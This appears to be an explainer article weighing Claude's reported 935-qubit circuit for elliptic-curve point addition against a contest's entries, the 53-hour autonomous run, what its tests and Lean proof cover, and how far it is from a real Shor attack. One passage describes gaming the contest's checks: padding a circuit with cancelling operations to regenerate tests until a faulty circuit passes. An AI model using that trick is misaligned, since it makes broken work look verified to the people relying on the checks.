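The contest counts the average number of Toffoli gates that a circuit executes. This can be lower than the number written into the circuit, because some gates run only after certain measurement results. 林 gives one number for Claude's circuit without saying which of the two it is. Counting every gate would only raise the contest's figures, so Claude's circuit would still lead the 948- and 980-qubit circuits, but the contest's lead in combined resource use might shrink.

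The test rules matter more for that lead. A contest entry has to pass 9,024 tests without a failure, which is nominally stricter than allowing 20 failures in 100,000. But the contest derives the test inputs from the circuit's description. A contestant can change the description by adding operations that cancel out, which produces a new set of tests, and can repeat this until the circuit happens to pass.

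The 1,151-qubit circuit passed the official tests but failed on about 192 of 100,000 independent inputs (0.192%), nearly ten times the limit in Claude's task. A circuit with this failure rate would pass a set of 9,024 random tests only about once in 30 million attempts. The authors disclose this problem and report the independent tests for that reason.

Long, Pender and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition*, describe a later version that fixed the earlier failures. It has 1,419 qubits and 1.356 million gates, and it had no failures on another 100,000 inputs. The product of its qubit and gate counts is 1.9 billion, about half that of Claude's circuit. So circuits with a lower product than Claude's existed even under similar limits on failure, though they need about 50% more qubits.

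### The 53-hour run

According to Anthropic's description, relayed in both press reports, Claude worked on point addition for about 53 hours with little human involvement. In Antipov's account, Claude's first rules for recovering past choices worked only on small examples. Claude then turned to mathematical analysis, derived new algebraic relations and found a general rule. After testing the rule numerically, it wrote a proof in Lean.

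This progress differs in kind from most of what Long and colleagues saw in their contest. Agents were good at implementing and refining ideas, but people devised the method behind the circuits with the lowest combined resource use. Researchers had published it for another purpose, and no agent in the contest's records applied it to point addition until Schrottenloher published a paper showing how. Agents then quickly improved his version. Long and colleagues caution that the contest had only just begun when the paper came out, so few people had yet set up agents to search the literature thoroughly.

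Claude also started from a published method, the seven-year-old divsteps, and contributed a way around the obstacle that had kept it out of reversible circuits. In July 2026, Luo and colleagues had listed the automated design of quantum arithmetic as an open question and suggested an evolutionary search with automatic checks on correctness and resources. Gu and colleagues published the results of such a search three months later.

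The running time is a poor measure of the search's effort. Neither press report gives the number of circuits tried or the computing power used, and a search that follows several approaches at once can do far more than 53 hours of work in that time.

### What the tests and the proof cover

The 100,000 random tests check the finished circuit, so they can catch mistakes made in turning the mathematics into gates, but only for the inputs tested.

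The Lean proof covers every input, but it covers only the mathematics, namely the worst-case number of rounds and, according to 林, the results used to recover past choices. It does not cover the circuit's code or the count of its Toffoli gates, so either could be wrong even if the proof is valid.

The circuit stops before the worst-case number of rounds, so the evidence that it rarely fails comes from the random tests. The proof does rule out the possibility that the method itself works only on typical inputs, which was a real possibility because Claude's first rules had failed beyond small examples.

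### Seven tasks or eight

The preprint and the announcement describe the overall result differently. In the preprint, Gu and colleagues report that the new circuits "significantly reduce both Toffoli and qubit counts" in seven of the eight tasks. For the eighth, they report a new design for modular inversion that "substantially improves the Toffoli–qubit trade-off".

In its summary, Anthropic introduces eight circuits and then states that Claude "found designs that improve on the best published circuits". It makes no exception for point addition, so readers could easily conclude that Claude beat the best earlier design for all eight, although Anthropic does not explicitly say so.

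The two statements are compatible if "improve" includes offering a better trade-off. Claude's point-addition circuit is an improvement for anyone with about 1,000 logical qubits available, but not for anyone with at least 1,446 or only 900. The preprint's wording is more precise, so it is the better one to cite.

### One addition is not an attack

An attack on a real key would have to run many point additions within Shor's algorithm. Long and colleagues write in the companion paper that their results concern individual additions, "not complete Shor computations", and the same is true of Claude's circuit.

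Even connecting an addition circuit to the rest of the algorithm takes extra resources. In the contest, one of the two points is an ordinary number known in advance. An efficient version of Shor's algorithm instead selects that point from a table using an address in superposition. When Long and colleagues adapted their 1,151-qubit circuit to do this, it needed 11 more qubits and about 30% more Toffoli gates. They left assembling a complete algorithm to future work.

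The 935 qubits are also logical, so a physical machine would need many more. Antipov adds that it would need complex control electronics and decoders fast enough to keep up with the errors. 林 describes the work as circuit design and resource estimation, with no test on quantum hardware.
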